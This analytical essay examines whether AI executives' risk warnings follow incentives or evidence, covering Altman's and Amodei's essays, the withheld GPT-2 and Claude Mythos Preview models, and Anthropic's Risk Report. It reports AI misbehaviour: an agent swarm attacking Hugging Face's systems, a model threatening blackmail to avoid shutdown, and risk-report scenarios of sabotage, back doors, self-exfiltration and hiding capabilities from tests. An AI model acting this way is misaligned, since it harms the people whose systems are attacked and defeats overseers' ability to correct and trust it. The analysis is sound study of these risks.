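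News of progress doesn't necessarily make rivals speed up. Ding notes that a lead too large to overcome would discourage them. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, companies that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but revealing capabilities can also make a disaster more likely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if all laboratories published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together. The results are compatible, since Ding's sender reveals one hazard and keeps its lead, while Gan's laboratories have no leads to keep. Real companies are closer to Ding's case. But a rival already using all the money and computing power it can get has little room to accelerate, whatever it hears.

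The most important restriction in Ding's model is that nobody can exaggerate. A laboratory without evidence must stay silent, and everyone believes a laboratory that speaks. The model therefore helps explain why companies might hide real hazards, but it cannot test the charge that they invent or inflate them. It also does not apply to forecasts about superhuman AI, because nobody can verify them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* drops the assumption of trust. In that model, two laboratories have private evidence of danger, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow its competitor down. Even a compelling warning can then fail to produce joint action. Suspicion could also worsen the problem Ding describes. A rival that dismissed the danger as marketing, but took the warning as a sign of progress, would have the same reason to try to catch up with the laboratory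 that issued it and less reason to be careful.

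## How leaders' essays changed as their companies grew

The published writing of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic shows that both were worried about superhuman AI before their companies existed. Altman's essays became calmer between 2015 and 2025, while Amodei's became more urgent between 2024 and 2026. Investors valued both companies more and more highly as these changes took place.

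### Sam Altman

In early 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his personal blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal rather than from malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He found it hard to say whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away. He gave no probability of disaster, but wrote in a second post that a good outcome was not "the default case".

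In that second post, Altman asked all governments to regulate the technology and watch for groups building it. He suggested that beyond a certain point developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, who was then a researcher with no company of his own.

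Altman therefore did not invent the danger to sell OpenAI's models, but he already had a financial interest in new technology because he made his living from start-ups. That June he told a conference, presumably half joking, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that Altman had also just invested in a company doing AI safety research.

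In December 2015 Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that would spread AI's benefits "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable about a world that destroys itself soon after sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Within a year, Altman had gone from asking governments to restrain AI developers to becoming a developer himself. This was probably his biggest change in position, and he made it when OpenAI had no product or shareholders.

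By February 2023 ChatGPT was famous and Microsoft had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI. A month earlier Altman had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future*). OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which Altman wrote, is more measured. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and commits the company to acting as if the risks were existential. But Altman now thought it was safest to keep releasing more powerful systems, because a gradual transition would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate. He mainly asked governments to stay informed about training runs "above a certain scale", though he also thought developers might eventually need an outside review before training new models.

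Releasing products was also how OpenAI made money. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the company to an oil firm that promises to deal very well with climate change later and keeps drilling. According to the post, such a firm might be lying, or it might be honest but biased by its profits towards waiting for a final proof that never comes. The second explanation fits Altman better, since he was still warning people in May 2023, when he signed the extinction statement and asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models.

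In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman says that humanity is "past the event horizon" and close to building superintelligence, a term he does not define. He never mentions extinction. The harms he describes are the loss of whole classes of jobs and small misalignments that affect hundreds of millions of users. His example of misalignment is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling.

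Altman's later essay returns to some of his 2015 ideas without the fear. In 2015 he warned that progress might "go vertical" and get out of control very quickly. He later wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward" but is really one smooth curve. He had also wanted a person to approve each step of self-improvement, but in the later essay he called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and presented it mainly as a reason to expect faster progress.

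So Altman's forecast had moved from perhaps a century away to close, while he described the danger much more mildly. The milder description would make sense if researchers had learned how to align a superintelligence, but the first step in his own plan was still to "solve the alignment problem". This is the most suspicious change in any of these essays. OpenAI was worth $300 billion by then, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A month earlier Altman had told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although he had asked for licences in 2023.

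Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it wouldn't be. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* agrees that he meant to persuade but finds nothing sinister in that. The plan's second step, making superintelligence cheap and widely available, was at least not recently invented for investors. It resembles OpenAI's founding promise, and in February 2025 Altman had suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025).

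Altman was still relaxed in mid-2026. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that his rivals expected this to happen sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that in July he said he was thinking, for the first time in over a decade, about what comes after superintelligence. He was replying to a post that discussed, among other things, an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on computer systems, including Hugging Face's.

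Growth alone did not keep OpenAI's public tone as calm as it had been in 2025. Its next major essay was much darker, and was written by its chief scientist, not Altman. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on September 6, recalls "the sobering fact" that people alive today will see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. According to Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and promises that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary, though it could not solve the problem alone. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two days later the company disclosed that its AI agents did three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. Within a week Altman was backing Amodei's call to slow down.

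### Dario Amodei

Amodei's best-known early essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), is about what could go right with AI. He explained at the start that he usually concentrated on risks, partly because AI companies that talk up the benefits can sound like propagandists. The essay's optimism is therefore poor evidence of how worried he was. Its definition of "powerful AI" is more useful, because he used it again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

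He also estimated in both 2024 and January 2026 that powerful AI was at least one to two years away, so his earliest date slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. He had always allowed that it could take longer.

The January essay ran to 20,000 words, by the count of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world and listed five things to worry about:

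- The geniuses might have aims of their own and try to take over.
- Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, most likely with biological weapons.
- A government or company might use them to seize power.
- They might put most people out of work, or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- The speed of change might cause harm that nobody has foreseen.

He included AI companies under the third heading and admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to do so. Someone writing only to promote his company would have left that out. He called the risk of misalignment real, but not inevitable or even probable from first principles. He gave no figure for it, and he thought that "our odds are good" if people acted decisively.

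His requests were modest. He supported transparency laws and limits on selling advanced chips to China, and wanted stronger rules only if stronger evidence appeared. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down.

Amodei noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year when it spoke up for regulation, despite warnings that this would hurt the company. Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, so the increase doesn't establish his point that candour hadn't hurt the company, or the reply a critic could make that raising fears had helped it. Quartz thought the essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before.

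His requests changed in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. The same month, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if developers in several countries agreed to it and could verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), it refused to pause alone because it thought this would only change who was in the lead. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the suggestion came days after Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

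By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace", because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of machines across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also conceded that Anthropic's long safety reports had a basic weakness, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

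Ball (2026) picks out that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and calls the essay "a real reversal". The reversal was smaller than the quotations suggest. In January Amodei already wanted to deny China chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. By September he thought companies could slow down much more than he had suggested in January, provided they did it together.

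Amodei's second essay on the subject, published in November, is more reassuring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading that month, which makes the change in tone look convenient for the company. But Amodei had also been optimistic in January, and in November he still wanted a slowdown enforced by law.

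| Date | Author | Company's position | When superhuman AI might arrive | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Altman | OpenAI does not exist | In ten years, or a hundred | Regulate development |
| February 2023 | Altman | Microsoft has just agreed to invest billions | Soon or far in the future | A gradual transition, with governments informed about large training runs |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Investors value Anthropic at over $60 billion within months | 2026 at the earliest | Keep democracies ahead in AI |
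| June 2025 | Altman | OpenAI is worth $300 billion | Humanity is "close" | Solve alignment, then make AI cheap and widespread |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Valuation up more than sixfold in a year | One to two years at the earliest | Transparency laws and chip controls |
| June 2026 | Amodei | $965 billion; has filed to sell shares | A year or two, if trends continue | Power to block dangerous models |
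| September 2026 | Amodei | Preparing the share sale | AI is already speeding up AI research | Coordinated slowdown |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Shares due to start trading | AI is passing humans in one field after another | A law that limits the pace |

### Money, evidence or audience

Altman became calmer as OpenAI grew, while Amodei became more alarmed as Anthropic grew, so money does not affect every leader in the same way. OpenAI's hundreds of millions of ordinary users may not want to hear that ChatGPT's successor could kill them, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has a reputation for safety to maintain. These differences could explain both trends, but such explanations are easy to devise afterwards, and two companies are too few to test this one.

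Incentives may show more clearly in what leaders ask for than in how frightened they sound. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they hinder the company. Karpf also says that Anthropic was winning the race by September, and a slowdown is most attractive to whoever is in front. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf's other complaint, that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", is weaker, because postponing a share sale would not in itself have made AI safer.

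If new evidence explains the changes, people who see the same evidence should move in the same direction. That didn't happen in June 2025, when Altman and Amodei had access to much the same research. Altman wrote about abundance in *The Gentle Singularity*. Five days earlier, Amodei had argued in the *New York Times* against the proposed ban on state AI laws and described a model that had threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. But in September 2026 Pachocki, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more caution within about a week, even though they compete with one another and have different customers. They may have influenced each other, and the public was already anxious, but the events of that summer are the simplest explanation.

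Amodei's change of mind also looks better because he had said in January what evidence would cause it. But he still judged for himself whether that evidence had arrived, and the incident he stressed most was a competitor's failure, although he acknowledged milder ones at Anthropic. His account of the past is more convenient. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense", because studying the weak models of the time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. The argument has some merit, but Amazon also agreed that year to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

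Both men also adjusted to their readers. In 2015 most people thought superhuman AI was impossible or very distant, and Altman called that complacency "sloppy, dangerous thinking". By 2025 many of his readers used ChatGPT and were nervous about it. Amodei thought public debate had been too sensational in 2023 and 2024 and had since swung too far towards opportunity, so in January 2026 he set out to "jolt people awake". An author can change emphasis to suit readers without changing any belief. But a change in readers is a weaker excuse for leaving out extinction altogether, because nervous readers would particularly want to know whether the head of OpenAI still thought superintelligence might kill everyone.

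Leaders of the other large developers have written fewer essays to compare. Mark Zuckerberg's nearest equivalent is *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter published in July 2025, on the day Meta reported its quarterly results. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would raise "novel safety concerns", but did not say what they were. Even this was a change from 2016, when he dismissed such fears, and it came as Meta was spending heavily to catch up. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have mostly made their arguments in interviews and short posts. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he incorporated xAI to develop such a model.

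### What a larger study could add

Eight essays by two men cannot establish how money affects warnings. Even if OpenAI's growth had no effect on Altman's three essays, there would be a one-in-three chance that their level of alarm rose or fell steadily from first to last. Company valuations and AI capabilities also rose together throughout the period, so an essay that followed one would appear to follow the other. The essays are also polished texts, and Amodei thanked "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on the January essay, so it may reflect what his colleagues thought prudent as much as what he feared.

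Researchers could do better by collecting everything these executives have said in public since 2015, including interviews, testimony and remarks to investors. At least two people would score each passage without knowing who said it or when. They would record whether the speaker mentioned extinction, gave a date or a probability, blamed their own models or AI in general, and asked for a binding law. Researchers could then compare the months before and after each funding round, bill, share filing and serious incident, and do the same for academics who hold no shares in AI companies.

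Incentives would be the most likely cause if executives changed their tone around funding rounds and the academics did not. If everyone became more worried after the Hugging Face attack, they were probably responding to the evidence. The most revealing comparison would be between what one executive told investors and legislators in the same week, because neither the technology nor the company's value would have had time to change.

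## Two models withheld as too dangerous

A company that keeps a finished model off the market may lose sales, so it risks more than a chief executive does by publishing an essay. The two best-known models that developers withheld, citing danger, are OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) later co-founded Anthropic.

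### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening line for a page or more in a matching style. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI published a version with 8 percent as many parameters and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing.

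Headlines soon called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but OpenAI's own wording was milder. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the problem. It did not mention extinction or loss of control. OpenAI also reported that a good sample usually took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It disclosed in a footnote that it had picked the published samples by hand.

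The company then released GPT-2 in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and waited for results from university researchers who had access to the larger versions. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out some of the samples. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

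OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but did not think that was good enough to use alone. If a detector misclassifies 5 percent of both machine-written and human-written articles, and 10 of 1,000 articles are machine-written, it would correctly flag about 10 articles and wrongly flag about 50.

With the final release in November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not know of every threat. A developer does not see what people do with a model once they can download it.

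By then the delay offered little protection against misuse. OpenAI had already spoken by August to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full-size model, explaining that it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. That is a reasonable purpose, but it is different from keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals.

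That August, MIT Technology Review recalled that some people had seen the original decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. Some circumstantial evidence supports the stunt theory. The announcement got far more attention than a technical paper normally would, and it ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and eventually gave the model away, so it was not using scarcity to charge more, and the delay cost it no revenue. The delay did annoy researchers who expected OpenAI, given its name, to publish its work, but this was a small drawback. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI believed.

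The kinds of misuse that OpenAI feared did appear several years later, with stronger models. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than 1,000 sites that published AI-written articles with little human oversight. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write articles and comments. It thought that using the models had not gained any of them much of an audience. In an experiment that year by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of recipients clicked on a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. OpenAI was wrong mainly in suspecting that GPT-2 was already good enough for such misuse.

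### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after a draft blog post about it had leaked from a badly configured website. The draft, which Platformer quotes, warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It also said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

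Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to let defenders use the model first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would search their own systems for flaws, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

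The press again simplified the message. A caption in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". Anthropic had written that it did not plan to make this model generally available, and that it hoped to sell similar ones once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous answers. Outsiders could later ask whether Anthropic had met that condition.

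Most of the technical evidence came from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They distinguish between finding a vulnerability (a weakness in software) and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly ever exploit them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting access. They were most concerned that the model could combine small exploits into a complete attack.

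The individual flaws that Anthropic described were less frightening than its summary. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They could not describe the worst flaws because over 99 percent of those they had found were still unpatched, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

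Anthropic offered two partial substitutes. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. But Anthropic paid those experts and sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the sample may not represent the thousands that nobody had reviewed. Anthropic also published hashes of documents describing some of the secret flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter would change the code. When Anthropic later publishes a document, anyone can confirm that it had the same text in April. Anthropic committed to publishing each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. This method prevents a company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it can't show that a flaw is serious.

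### The outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview the same month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

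AISI was careful about what this meant. Its simulated networks had no staff fighting back, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could only conclude that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. (Break-ins during later tests showed that Anthropic's models could also get into some real companies' systems.)

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rival model that was on general sale, completed the first in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that 6 and 3 reflect a real difference, but GPT-5.5 was evidently not far behind. Both models also exceeded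 the trend AISI had estimated earlier, in which the length of hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every 4.7 months.

The most thorough review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on June 11, 2026. It reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

To compare models' ability to write exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into a single index and plotted scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have predicted a model this capable around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Although these ranges overlap, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits, because it scored clearly higher on newer and harder tests.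 Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, so those tests could reveal little about the gap between them. Some sceptics had also compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos Preview.

It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations, and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Organisations often record flaws some time after discovering them, so the count will probably rise further.

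But spending on the search rose at the same time. Carlini and colleagues had found the OpenBSD flaw, along with several dozen other problems, in a search that cost under $20,000. The $100 million in Glasswing credits would pay for 5,000 searches of that size, and OpenAI was funding its own programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE claims that even small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. But an attacker would have to find a flaw in millions of lines of code, which is harder than recognising one.

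Epoch AI's other main evidence comes from curl, a code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That may be true, but curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and there may have been almost nothing left to find. The result is therefore a poor guide to what the model would find in rarely checked software, such as a hospital booking system that nobody has checked in ten years.

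Companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite security researchers but noted that it had found no new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI warns against treating these partners as neutral, since Anthropic gave them free credits. They may also have worried about losing access. Anthropic chose the partners itself, whereas *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that testers would not fear being cut off for publishing unflattering results.

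Anthropic described a real advance, and its best-supported claims were about exploits, which it says worried it most. Schneier's remark that many smaller models were just as capable is more accurate about finding flaws than about exploiting them. The announcement left readers to assume that the thousands of discoveries came mostly from a better model, when some probably came from a bigger budget.

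### The public release in June

On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from limiting such a model to a handful of organisations to selling one to everybody.

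The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic later said that governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Much of this testing must therefore have been under way when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not exist. Perhaps it did not count them as developed until the tests were finished. But anyone who read the June 2 post would have expected a much longer wait.

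Fable 5 uses separate AI systems to spot requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passes those requests to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. An outside contest with more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks the forbidden abilities in general, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Approved defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Both models cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview.

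Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company had also resisted White House requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

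In April Anthropic stressed how far ahead its model was, and in June it stressed how ordinary the leaked ability was. Both claims can be true, because Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, but each suited the company at the time. By June it was preparing its share sale, and Bove notes that investors might be wary of a company whose best product the government could switch off. Months of warnings about Mythos had probably made officials more willing to do that. OpenAI suffered too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

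### Lost sales or useful scarcity

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Cyberattacks |
| What the company held back | Files that anyone could have copied and kept | Paid access that the company could withdraw |
| Who could use the full model early | Selected research partners | About 50 organisations, then about 200; AISI |
| How outsiders checked the claims | Partners' studies and independent copies, over several months | AISI's tests within weeks; Epoch AI's review after two months |
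| Time until general release | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, for a similar model with safeguards |
| Sales lost | None, because OpenAI had no product | Unknown |

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once it had published the model, and it had no safeguards to add, so the only precaution available was to wait. Anthropic kept control of its model and could sell some of its abilities while blocking others. This made it easier for Anthropic to abandon its caution quickly and gave it a commercial reason to do so.

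Outsiders checked the claims about Mythos Preview faster than those about GPT-2, but they depended more on the developer to do it. In 2019, anyone with modest funds could build a copy of GPT-2 and test how well it wrote. Nobody outside a few wealthy companies could have rebuilt Mythos Preview, so AISI and the Glasswing partners needed Anthropic's permission to test it.

Nobody has published the figures that would settle whether Altman's jibe about marketing was fair. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of Mythos Preview while OpenAI was selling a competitor. That could have been expensive, though customers who wanted the model could still buy Anthropic's older ones. Anthropic charged approved users two and a half times what it later charged for Fable, but most of them were spending free credits, so the higher price was less of a benefit than it looks. The $100 million of credits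 covered usage that would have cost $40 million at June prices. Anthropic also started selling Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, while its skill at finding them was getting wide attention.

A shortage of computing power may matter more than any of this. When Anthropic launched Fable, it expected to have trouble meeting demand and planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. If it could not have served Mythos Preview to the public in April anyway, withholding the model cost almost nothing and is weak evidence of how worried the company was. Internal sales forecasts and computing plans from that spring would show whether Anthropic had the capacity. If it did, and expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by waiting, the marketing theory would be hard to maintain.

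Researchers could test the accuracy of the warning without knowing anyone's motives. They could take 50 pieces of software as they stood in March 2026, give Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same budget to search each one for flaws, and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. That would separate the effect of the model from that of the money spent. Readers could also count how many of Anthropic's hashes now link to a document, and ask the maintainers of the affected software how serious the flaws were.

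On June 2, Anthropic also said it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards, and warned that cyberattacks could then become much more frequent. If such models are on sale without safeguards by June 2027 and attacks have barely increased, the April warning will look exaggerated, unless attacks stayed low because Glasswing's partners had fixed enough of the flaws.

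## Whether system cards report unwelcome findings

Anyone with access to Mythos Preview could test Anthropic's claims about hacking by having the model attack a practice network. A claim that a model probably won't cause a catastrophe is much harder to test. Readers have to follow the company's argument, and the company chose which tests to run, what to compare the results with and how to word the conclusion.

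Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is a good place to look for those choices because it is recent and sets out much of its reasoning as numbered claims. Its 186 pages cover three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

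### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic begins its argument by choosing which harms to count. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including a model quietly doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is too narrow because much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a by-product of what the agents were doing, not their aim. Anthropic also leaves cyberattacks out of the three dangers, although hacking was its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview four months earlier.

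Anthropic sorts misalignment into forms it already knows about, unknown forms that would appear in many situations, and unknown forms that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For example, with a probability of 2 percent, harm of $100 billion and safeguards that miss 10 percent of it, the expected loss would be $200 million. If all three figures were twice as large, the loss would be eight times as large, or $1.6 billion. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and Anthropic states its conclusions in words rather than numbers.

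| Step in the argument | Anthropic's conclusion | What Anthropic had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Can the models do much in secret? | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Which tests of secrecy to run |
| Misalignment already found | Expected harm is low | The threshold: only catastrophic harm counts |
| Unknown misalignment in many situations | Very unlikely | Which earlier models and training methods to compare with |
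| Unknown misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | How far to rely on past experience |
| Would safeguards prevent the harm? | "Likely" or "somewhat likely" | Which tests of its own monitoring to rely on |
| Misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Risk is low | Which attackers to consider |
| Overall | Low | The wording |

Anthropic tested how well its models reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of what they do write, disguise their actions and choose when to act. The models did badly, but a model that was very good at hiding things might also recognise these tests and hide its ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its judgement about its models' capacity for secrecy could be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

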